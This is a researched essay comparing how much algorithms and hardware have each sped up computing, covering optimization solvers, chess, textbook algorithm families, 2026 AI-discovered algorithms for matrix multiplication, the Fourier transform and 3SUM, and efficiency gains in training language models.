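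Nobody seems to have run the model on a 1988 computer, and few machines of that year could have held it in memory. The numbers match a test by Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) reports that he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4 in November 2002, and that it took 29.8 days to solve the model, which had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On the same machine, the 1997 version took an hour and a half and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, a measured speedup of about 43,500 times over the 1988 version. The 82-year figure probably comes from multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to allow for slower processors.

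The main objection is that this comparison relies on one model. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thought Grötschel had very likely chosen it because its speedup was large, and the presidential advisers themselves called it "just one example". Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports that across a whole set of test models, algorithms made linear programming about 3,300 times faster from 1988 to 2004, while machines made it about 1,600 times faster. Software's gain was therefore about twice that of hardware, compared with 43 times for the single model.

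The word "algorithms" is also used loosely here. The primal simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, solved the planning model in 59 seconds. Programmers had since found better rules for choosing each step and better ways to handle tables of numbers that are mostly zeros. Some of these improvements are algorithmic progress and some are implementation efficiency, and timing whole programs cannot separate the two.

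### Optimization solvers from 2001 to 2020

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) covers a later period and more solvers. The researchers compared three commercial programs from around 2001 with five from around 2020, counting only the fastest time from each generation on each problem. To measure the hardware speedup, they ran the same old program on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and on a modern desktop computer. The desktop was 21 times faster on average over 33 linear programs, ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times faster. A second test with a different method gave a speedup of 20 times.

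On the modern desktop, the new solvers were about 9 times faster than the old ones on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers (a company cannot send half a truck, for example). The table gives these results and the earlier ones as yearly rates.

| Comparison | Period | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planning model (Grötschel) | 1988–2003 | 1,000× (58% a year) | 43,000× (104% a year) |
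| Linear test set (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 1,600× (59% a year) | 3,300× (66% a year) |
| Linear test set (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 20× (16% a year) | 9× (12% a year) |
| Mixed-integer test set (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 20× (16% a year) | 50× (22% a year) |

Algorithms kept roughly level with hardware in three of the four rows, and they are far ahead only in the hand-picked example. The boundary between the columns is uncertain, however, because most of the old programs could use only one processor core and the new ones could use eight, so the algorithm column includes gains from the extra cores. The hardware column shows only how much a new machine speeds up a program that nobody has rewritten. Even the 1,000-fold hardware gain in Grötschel's example came mostly from higher clock rates, as *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011) points out, and these speed up old programs automatically.

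Mixed-integer solvers improved mainly by searching less. A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the easier linear program. If the answer calls for 3.5 trucks, it creates two problems, one allowing at most three trucks and the other requiring at least four. It keeps splitting until it can prove that no remaining branch beats the best whole-number plan it has found. Better preparation and extra constraints called cutting planes rule out fractional answers before the splitting starts. On one problem, an old solver on the Pentium III examined 28,354 branches in 32 hours, while a new solver on the desktop examined one and finished in under three seconds.

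This success limits the gains from newer hardware, which now improves largely by adding cores. Extra cores help most when there are many branches to explore at once. The new programs solved 25 of Koch's 339 mixed-integer problems without any branching, compared with 2 for the old ones. In the SAT experiment, by contrast, better algorithms made faster hardware more useful.

### Problems that averages leave out

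The 50-fold average covers only 105 of the 339 mixed-integer problems, because it requires solution times from both old and new solvers. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems in the newest collection within a day on the modern computer. The new solvers solved those 149 in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. This may be the largest improvement in the study, but it has no speedup factor because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed.

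Analysts can assign the old program a time for problems it could not solve, but the speedup then depends on the time they choose. If each failure counts as the time limit, Koch and colleagues get a speedup of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a one-day limit. If a failure counts as ten times the one-day limit, a common scoring convention, the speedup is 1,647, and at a hundred times the limit it is 8,125. They therefore report the 50-fold speedup and the unsolved problems separately.

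Giving the old solvers more time would have helped very little. Only 14 problems took them between two hours and a day, so a machine twelve times faster would have brought only those 14 within two hours. Koch and his co-authors say that typically a better algorithm first makes a problem solvable, and then algorithms and hardware both cut the time until the problem is easy. A forecaster who extends only the average speedup misses that first step. Test collections can also overstate progress, because companies tune their solvers to the public ones and people rarely add problems that existing programs solve at once.

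Unsolved problems may also explain why two estimates of progress in mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2007 differ so much. Bixby multiplied the gains between successive versions of CPLEX and got a factor of 29,530, or 90% a year. Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly, apparently on models from the same collection, and found an average factor of 68, or 30% a year. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the models within the 30,000-second limit, so the direct comparison probably understates the gain. But Bixby's method of multiplying ten separate estimates also compounds any bias they share.

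The result of Bixby's swap depends on this choice. He calculated that a 2015 solver on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than a 1991 solver on a 2015 machine. If Lodi's factor replaces Bixby's for the years to 2007, the two combinations are about equally fast, as they were for SAT. The true ratio is probably between these two estimates.

### Solvers on graphics processors

In 2020 Koch and his co-authors knew of no leading solver that used graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems run on. GPUs perform thousands of simple operations at once, but the steps of the simplex method mostly have to happen in order. Developers have since turned to PDLP, a method that starts from a rough answer and improves it in many small steps. Each step mainly multiplies a table of numbers by a list, which a GPU can do by dividing the work among its many units.

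The speed of GPU solvers relative to conventional ones varies enormously from problem to problem. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that a GPU solver was 2.3 times slower than the leading conventional one on a standard benchmark in February 2025. On one very large network problem, Nvidia measured a 5,000-fold speedup. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) compares five GPU solvers with Gurobi on large problems. The fastest GPU solver finished one of them in 3.2 seconds, while Gurobi took 1,862 seconds. On another, Gurobi took about 7 minutes, the fastest GPU solver took 3.6 hours, and the other four had not finished after five hours.

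Conventional solvers were still competitive in October 2026. In *gpuGEM* (2026), the GPU solver beat Gurobi by factors of 1.6 to 2.5 on three of ten models of metabolism, but lost on both smaller and larger ones. On two of the small models, PDLP needed 820 and 4,785 times as many steps as Gurobi. Accuracy is another weakness of GPU solvers. The one in *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025), which uses a method other than PDLP, solved significantly fewer linear programs than Gurobi when the test required high precision.

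GPUs help more consistently with presolving, the simplification a solver does before its main work. *GPU-Accelerated Presolving for Linear Programming* (2026) found an 11-fold speedup on one benchmark, which saved about half a second per problem, and a 42-fold speedup on another, which saved about 30 seconds per problem.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of hardware, because the algorithm changes along with the chip. The results also depend on how much conventional hardware is considered a fair match for a GPU. *H-PDLP* (2026), for example, gives conventional solvers 16 processor cores and GPU solvers one core plus an Nvidia H100. Running an old simplex program on the GPU machine would not isolate the effect of hardware either, since the program would gain almost nothing from the H100.

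### Chess and other domains

Grace compared gains from algorithms and hardware beyond optimization in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced AI. She looked at SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes the solvers above) and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Koch and his co-authors later found rates within that range for linear programming and above it for mixed-integer programming.

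Grace's evidence varies in quality. The physics examples came from a report that argued for more spending on simulation, and its writers probably picked cases that had improved a great deal. In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but the computing time behind each record grew about ten-thousandfold, and Grace could not determine how much of the progress came from better methods. She trusted competitions more, because their organizers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. SAT solvers in competitions improved by only 5 to 15% a year, much less than in surveys that used problems chosen afterwards.

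Chess has the longest record, with programs gaining about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about 75%. Estimating hardware's share of the gain requires knowing how much a faster machine improves the same program. In the 1970s Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play each other while searching to different depths, and found that each additional level added about 200 points. Searching one level deeper requires about six times the speed, and the benefit shrank once programs passed 2,000 points.

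Later estimates of the gain from doubling processor speed ranged from almost nothing to about 60 points. When processor speed grew 52% a year, it doubled about every 20 months, so hardware could have contributed anything from almost none to about 36 of the 50 points gained each year. This range is consistent with Grace's conclusion that hardware produced around half of the progress, but also with quite different shares.

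Chess ratings can easily mix gains from hardware and software. In 2008 the top rating on a Swedish list of chess programs jumped just as its organizers moved to much faster computers and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings also jumped on other lists that had not changed their machines, and without those lists an analyst would have attributed the whole Swedish gain to hardware.

### Whether faster hardware produces better algorithms

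It is odd that algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, because huge companies develop chips through coordinated investment, while small groups of specialists develop most algorithms one problem at a time. The economist Robin Hanson discussed this coincidence on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after seeing a draft of Grace's study. He considered several explanations and favoured the one in which hardware gains drive algorithm gains. He suggested that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but cannot test most of them until computers are fast enough. He later suggested a variant, in which people already know the better algorithms, but these have so much fixed overhead that they are worth using only on bigger machines.

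The history of optimization offers some support. According to Bixby, when IBM's 360 computers arrived, solving existing problems faster was perhaps less important than being able to try methods that had been unworkable. PDLP on GPUs also fits Hanson's variant, since a method that takes thousands of times as many steps is attractive only on a chip that runs each step very quickly.

Hanson's hypothesis also implies that algorithms that work step by step should improve more slowly once the speed of single processors stops growing quickly, while algorithms for parallel machines should keep improving. Linear programming roughly matches the first part of this prediction. Between the two periods in the table, the yearly gain from hardware fell from 59% to 16%, and the gain from algorithms fell from 66% to 12%. Bixby reported little progress in linear programming algorithms after 2004, when clock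 rates levelled off. But the same pattern would appear if researchers had used up the easiest improvements by then.

Mixed-integer programming fits less well. Gurobi's developers measured a nearly 40-fold gain between 2009 and 2015, or roughly 80% a year, while single processors were improving far more slowly. They calculated the gain by multiplying version-to-version results and ran the tests on a four-core machine, so the figure may be too high and may partly reflect parallel computing. Some earlier progress did not depend on new hardware either. Bixby attributes the largest jump in CPLEX's speed, in 1998, to a "theoretical backlog" of published ideas, some decades old, that commercial programmers had not yet used.

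If Hanson is right, subsidies for hardware research would also lead to better algorithms, while subsidies for algorithm research would mostly speed up discoveries that were coming anyway. He also concluded that self-improving software would be less likely to make huge gains if it redesigned its own algorithms without getting faster hardware.

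## How much algorithms have improved since the 1940s

Companies pay for solvers and researchers hold competitions between them, so solvers may have improved more than most algorithms. To measure progress in algorithms generally, Sherry and Thompson took 11 fields, from cryptography to bioinformatics, and chose a leading textbook in each for every decade since the 1960s. Some fields are too young to have had textbooks that early, which left 57 books. They identified 113 algorithm families from the problems that the textbook writers considered important. Each family contains all the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. They then used 1,137 research papers to trace the families' histories.

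A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it reduced its family's worst-case asymptotic complexity, meaning that the number of steps on the hardest input of each size grew more slowly than before as inputs got larger. The 113 families had 163 such improvements in about eighty years. To get a yearly rate for a family, Sherry and Thompson divided the number of steps its original algorithm takes by the number its best one takes, and spread that factor evenly over the years.

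The hardware comparison uses SPECint results from 1978 to 2017. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the total hardware gain at a factor of 50,000, or about 32% a year.

| Problem size (n) | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. A mean would describe neither group, so the median and the share of families that improved faster than hardware are more useful.

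### Why the answer depends on problem size

Suppose an algorithm family improved only once in forty years, from n² steps to n log n. In the earlier sorting example, this change saved 100-fold for a list of a thousand items and 50,000-fold for a million, which is equivalent to 12% and 31% a year. For a billion items, the saving is 33-million-fold, or 54% a year. Whether this family improved faster than hardware therefore depends on the length of the list. The median family in the study overtakes hardware only at a problem size of about 1.06 trillion.

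Most of the speedup calculated for a billion items is over a program that nobody would have run. A quadratic method would take 10¹⁸ steps on a list that long, or about 32 years at a billion steps a second. The better algorithm made a new task possible, as the newer solvers did for problems that no old solver could finish.

The families above 1,000% a year are extreme cases of this. Most of them began with a method whose steps grow exponentially with n and later got one whose steps grow as a fixed power of n. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock, which is easy with one dial and almost impossible with fifty. One of these families covers the problem of arranging a search tree so that the items people look up most often are quickest to reach. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published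 one that takes about n² steps, and two other researchers found one that takes n log n. No plausible improvement in hardware could have matched gains like these, but beyond that the yearly percentages mean little.

### Rare, large steps

The maximum subarray problem asks which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that took n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and soon found one that took n². Michael Shamos reduced this to n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane reduced it to n. For a list of a million numbers, the number of steps fell by a factor of a trillion in five years. There has been no further reduction, since any method has to read all n numbers. Averaged over 1977 to 2021, the improvement was 87% a year, although there was none in the last 39 of those 44 years.

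Most algorithm families go much longer before their first large improvement. Sherry and Thompson estimate that a family with a cubic algorithm had a 1.55% chance each year of moving to a quadratic one, which implies an average wait of about 65 years. A quadratic family had only a 0.5% chance each year of moving to a linear algorithm.

Progress was fastest in the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known by then. New families and improvements both became rarer in later decades. Sherry and Thompson give three possible reasons: some algorithms were already optimal, researchers had used up the easy ideas, or they had moved to approximate methods. More research can't improve an algorithm that is already optimal, but if the remaining ideas are just hard to find, a better researcher might still find them.

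The slowdown also makes it harder to compare algorithms with current hardware. At n = 1 million, the median family improved by 15% a year, while ordinary desktop systems have recently improved by 10.5% a year. But the 15% is an average that includes the 1970s, and recent algorithms of this kind have probably improved more slowly.

### What the study leaves out

Sherry and Thompson counted only algorithms guaranteed to give exact answers. They excluded approximate algorithms and problems without a precise right answer, such as finding edges in a photograph. Their evidence therefore leaves out most of machine learning and many practical methods for routing and scheduling.

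Using the worst case also hides progress. Quicksort, one of the most widely used sorting methods, usually takes about n log n steps but can take n² on some inputs, so by this standard it is no better than the simple methods it replaced. Every known SAT algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential method to another as no effective improvement, so their measure leaves out the large gains in the solver experiments.

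Two other omissions make algorithms look more useful than they were. The researchers dated each improvement from its publication, but programmers may adopt it decades later or never. They also counted steps rather than running time, although a method with fewer steps can lose time fetching data from scattered places in memory. But they did not count savings in memory or better use of parallel processors, either.

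Algorithms with better asymptotic complexity may have larger constant factors, which could cancel the gains. Only 11% of the papers reported full step counts, so Sherry and Thompson worked out others from the published outlines of the algorithms. For instance, one sorting method listed as O(n) has four loops and takes 4n steps. They could do this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families, and found that full step counts improved by almost the same amount as complexity alone. This is good evidence that constants rarely cancel the gains, at least for algorithms simple enough to analyse this way. The other 35% of families probably include a disproportionate number of complicated algorithms. Fast matrix multiplication is the best-known case where constants do cancel the gains, and AI made one of its most striking discoveries in 2026 in that area.

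### What AI found in 2026

The ordinary method of multiplying two n by n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two matrices, each cut into four blocks, with seven block products instead of eight. Using the same method to multiply the blocks themselves, and so on down, lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later researchers reduced it to 2.371177, according to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026).

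On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, produced by one of its models, that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof did not construct an algorithm. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the mathematics OpenAI released that autumn, notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass supplied an explicit algorithm four weeks later.

Pass's method computes many polynomial products with fewer multiplications. Suppose a program has to multiply a polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. It instead multiplies A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. When the program shifts and adds the results, almost everything cancels except A times P₁ at one end and A times the last polynomial at the other, with a gap between them. The program can then work backwards to every other product, and the gap has room for part of one extra product. So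 c multiplications give c + 2 results, from inputs only slightly longer than the originals.

Repeating this in many variables, and for every dimension of the matrices, allows any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, barely below the old record of 2.371, and with c = 100 it gives 2.261. The result approaches 2.25 only as c grows without limit. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 reduces the number of operations about threefold, ignoring constant factors.

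OpenAI's models also reduced the number of steps needed to compute the Fourier transform, which converts a signal such as a sound recording into the frequencies it contains. The direct method takes n² steps for n samples, and the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. Some of the gains in autumn 2026 were tiny. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026) concerns a saving by a factor of about (log n)^0.003, which is less than 1% for a million samples. Then, on 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that about n times the square root of log n steps are enough. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the method processes many signals together, predicts almost every output with a low-degree polynomial, and then corrects the few outputs where the prediction fails.

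With a million samples, the new method takes about 4.5 times fewer steps than the FFT, ignoring constant factors, because it replaces a factor of about 20 with the square root of 20. With a billion samples, it takes only 5.5 times fewer. The FFT had cut the number of steps by a factor of 50,000 at a million samples, so most of the possible gain came in 1965.

Anthropic's Claude found faster methods for two other textbook problems. 3SUM asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. The usual methods take n² and n³ steps, and decades of work had reduced these by less than any fixed power of n. Many researchers assumed that nobody could do better, and used that assumption to build a theory of which other problems must be hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska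 Williams, 2026) presents Claude's methods, which take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

The method computes only selected entries of a matrix product. It starts from a 1982 algorithm for multiplying long, thin matrices and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Researchers already knew how to convert 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems into this one, and had developed these conversions to argue that the matrix problem was hard. Because of the same conversions, the new method also led to faster algorithms for many families of problems, including one for comparing RNA structures.

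Later in October, Majdoddin (2026, *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions*) used Claude models to lower the exponents to about 1.9945 and 2.9945. The saving in the exponent for 3SUM is about seven times as large as before but still tiny.

| Problem | Steps before | Steps now | Saving before constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 10,000 × 10,000 matrices | n^2.371 | n^2.25 | 3× |
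| Fourier transform of a million samples | n log n | about n√(log n) | 4.5× |
| 3SUM with a million numbers | about n² | n^1.9945 | 1.08× |
| Shortest paths between 10,000 points | about n³ | n^2.9945 | 1.05× |

These discoveries came quickly. According to a Chinese news report, *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's collection of mathematics had 730 manuscripts by late November, and the selected results had taken an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing each. Many of the manuscripts have nothing to do with algorithms, but a handful of algorithmic improvements in two months is still remarkable compared with the roughly two a year that people made across all 113 families. The results also suggest that some families had stalled because the remaining ideas were hard to find, not because the algorithms were optimal.

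### Whether anyone can use the new methods

None of the new methods in the table is practical yet. Pass calls the matrix algorithm "galactic", the field's term for a method whose constants are so large that it is never worth using on a real problem. Even for a modest c, the packing needs many variables and repeated rounds before it saves anything, so the smallest matrix it would speed up is far too large for any computer.

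The Fourier result has a different problem because OpenAI's model of computation counts only weighted sums, while real programs spend much of their time moving data through memory. Maier points out that the proof gives no explicit constants for the faster method. The proof also allows multipliers that may be huge or sensitive to rounding errors. Commenting on an earlier OpenAI result, the mathematician Cook (2026) wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform* that the FFT was no longer the fastest method "in some VERY theoretical sense".

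For 3SUM, the asymptotic saving is too small to matter in practice, even ignoring constant factors. With Majdoddin's exponent, n would have to be about 10⁵⁵ to halve the number of steps. Earlier researchers had already reduced the n² running time by powers of log n. A single factor of log n is about 20 for a million numbers, and the new saving exceeds log n only once n has about 600 digits.

Simpler versions may eventually do better. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, by Karingula and Lovett (2026), shortened the core of the method from about 18 pages to 7, with slightly worse exponents. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, by Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), solved 3SUM in about five pages using little more than repeated addition and subtraction. Programmers are more likely to implement a short method, but it would still need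 a much better exponent to beat the usual one.

Another OpenAI result is an algorithm that multiplies n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026) says in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that researchers widely believed this was impossible. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) calls this algorithm galactic too, along with most, but not all, of the year's AI discoveries.

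A better exponent is most likely to matter in cryptography, because the numbers involved are so large. The standard attack on a common type of elliptic-curve key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of 2²⁵⁶. Buterin mentions rumours of an attack that takes only the cube root, which would be about 7 trillion times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. He thinks it would make some systems now in use vulnerable to an extremely expensive attack.

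### When a lower bound ends progress

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. The proof for the maximum subarray problem is obvious, but most are very hard to find. For matrix multiplication, researchers knew only that any method needs at least some constant multiple of n² operations, since it has to produce n² entries. Many hoped that the true exponent was 2, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described efforts to reach it.

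OpenAI's model ended that search on 24 November 2026 by proving that the exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If an algorithm beat 9/4, repeated use of it could shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would become smaller than a separately proved minimum, which is a contradiction. The computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that the proof surprised him more than the value of the exponent. He had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

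For 10,000 by 10,000 matrices, an exponent of 2 would have reduced the number of steps by another factor of ten, but the proof rules that out. The proof for the Fourier transform shows that any method in the same model needs at least some constant multiple of n√(log n) steps. Neither algorithm family can have another large improvement of the kind Sherry and Thompson counted. 3SUM and shortest paths have no matching lower bound, so their exponents could still fall substantially.

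However, a limit on the exponent can be far from what programs achieve. According to the matrix proof, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n, which is 500 million for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns. The ordinary method uses a trillion multiplications, 2,000 times as many. Large constants stand in the way of practical progress, and nobody knows how far researchers can reduce them.

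Lower bounds also apply only to methods that satisfy the proof's assumptions. Computer scientists had proved decades earlier that finding shortest paths takes about n³ steps if an algorithm only adds distances and picks the smallest. Claude's method avoids that limit by turning the distances into a different problem and counting triangles in a network. A 1973 proof that the Fourier transform needs about n log n steps assumed that no multiplier was larger than 1, so the new method must use larger ones. The matrix bound covers exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, so a program can do less work if most of the entries are zero or an approximate answer is acceptable.

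Otherwise, further speed has to come from smaller constant factors, better implementation and faster hardware. These have long been the main sources of speed for ordinary matrix multiplication. The 53,000-fold speedup in Leiserson's lecture, for example, left the number of arithmetic operations unchanged.

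## Efficiency gains in training and running AI models

Developers still multiply the matrices in neural networks by the ordinary method. Training has become more efficient mainly because better designs and better data let a model reach the same ability with fewer multiplications. Researchers can't calculate these savings on paper, the way Sherry and Thompson did for sorting, because they don't know in advance how many steps a network needs to learn to tell a cat from a dog. They have to train old and new kinds of network and compare them, or infer the savings from published results.

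Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. If an older training method reaches a certain score with C operations and a newer method reaches the same score with C/f(C) operations, the function f is the newer method's compute-equivalent gain. If f(C) is 3, the newer method needs a third of the computation.

Many estimates treat f as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) treats it as a function of C, because improvements can be scale-dependent. A method that cuts computation by a factor of 5 in a small experiment may cut it by a factor of 100 in a large training run. Sometimes f is undefined because the older method stops improving before it reaches the newer one's score, however much computation it gets. The solver experiments had the same difficulty with problems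 that no old solver could finish.

### Early estimates for images and text

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, started from AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Their copy put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test photographs. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match that accuracy. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs and half as many operations per pass. The computation required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Moore's law would give an 11-fold gain between 2012 and 2019.

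Small decisions affect this result. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 of its 90 passes, when it had reached 78.8%, the gain would have been 30 instead of 44. The choice of accuracy target matters far more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that the computation needed to classify 60% of photographs correctly on the first guess halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. The second rate, equivalent to a gain of roughly 250,000 times a year, should not be extrapolated, because older methods could probably barely reach 88% with any amount of computation, which makes almost any newer method look enormously better.

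For language models, the best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to them. The formula predicts a model's loss, L, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because language is partly unpredictable, and the other letters are constants. To represent progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each piece of text became more useful at a steady exponential rate, so they multiplied N by e^(at) and D by e^(bt), where t is the year. Training takes about 6ND operations, so efficiency grows at the rate a + b.

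"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, using the preferred version of its formula, that the computation required for a given loss fell by half every 8.4 months, which is a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval for this halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper extrapolates to a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, a figure that later work often applies to the whole period from 2012. The total is very sensitive to the rate, since halving every 8.4 months gives only about 7,400 times over nine years. Meanwhile, the computation that developers used for training grew about a million-fold, so even on the higher estimate, more of the improvement came from using more computation.

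Ho and colleagues were cautious about the figure of 22,000. Their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000 times, and they warned that some recent methods might give little benefit in small models.

### How a statistical fit can mislead

The formula has to separate the effect of the amount of data on model quality from the effect of time, although both increased together. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better methods than others, and that developers choose how much data to use partly based on how well their methods work.

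Suppose a company with better methods matches its rivals using less data. In the published results, models trained on more data then look hardly better than models trained on less, so a curve fitted to those results shows little benefit from extra data. Any year-to-year improvement therefore appears equivalent to a huge amount of extra data, which makes the estimate of algorithmic progress too high.

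There is some evidence that this happened. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Estimating the rate of progress involves dividing by β, so the estimate could be about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole rate, a gain of 2.7 times a year would shrink to 12% a year, well below the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar.

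Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if the companies with the most data also have the best methods. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true growth rate of 45% a year, and moderate correlations produced estimates of 16.5% or 93%. Better statistics will not easily fix this, so he recommends experiments in which researchers choose the method and the amount of computation.

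### Two changes that account for most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on small language models, comparing the Transformer with an older network, the LSTM. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and nearly all large language models use it. An LSTM reads a text one piece at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can look directly at every earlier piece.

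The researchers began with ablations: they changed one component of a modern model back to an older or alternative version and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from a better way of keeping the network's internal numbers within a sensible range. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67 times, a better way of representing word order 1.44 times, and a better activation function (the rule that sets how strongly each unit responds) 1.17 times. Changing the schedule for the size of the parameter adjustments made less than 5% difference.

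Multiplying all the separate gains, including the move from the LSTM to an early Transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7 times. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a complete modern Transformer with an LSTM at the same easy target, the gain was only 7.9 times. Developers choose components that work well together, so putting one old part into a modern model probably does more damage than the part did in its original setting. Multiplying the results of separate ablations will therefore overstate progress.

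Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for improvements they could not easily test, such as better training text, to their ablation results. The total was about 76 times, hundreds of times less than 22,000. To see whether scale could explain the difference, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. The loss above the unavoidable minimum fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as the target became harder.

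Setting the two curves equal gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in computation (C) nearly doubles the gain. At the roughly 1.3 × 10²² operations a notable model used in 2023, the extrapolated gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers is a factor of 352.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide computation between model size and training text. Under a rule published in 2020, a developer with ten times the computation would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. A 2022 study found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The older rule wastes little computation near the scales at which researchers tested it, but it wastes more in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7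 by 2023, assuming that developers had been following the older rule.

The other improvements they included, whose benefit they treated as constant, contributed a factor of 2.6. The total gain is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit by logarithms, which gives the two scale-dependent changes 88% of the total. The gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, many small improvements, errors in the extrapolation, or an older estimate that was too high.

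The 3,360 figure is much less certain than the measurements behind it. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the extrapolation covers models that used more than ten thousand times as much computation. Raising or lowering the difference between the two exponents by 25%, with the curves still matched to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the same study extrapolated to more than 20,000. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

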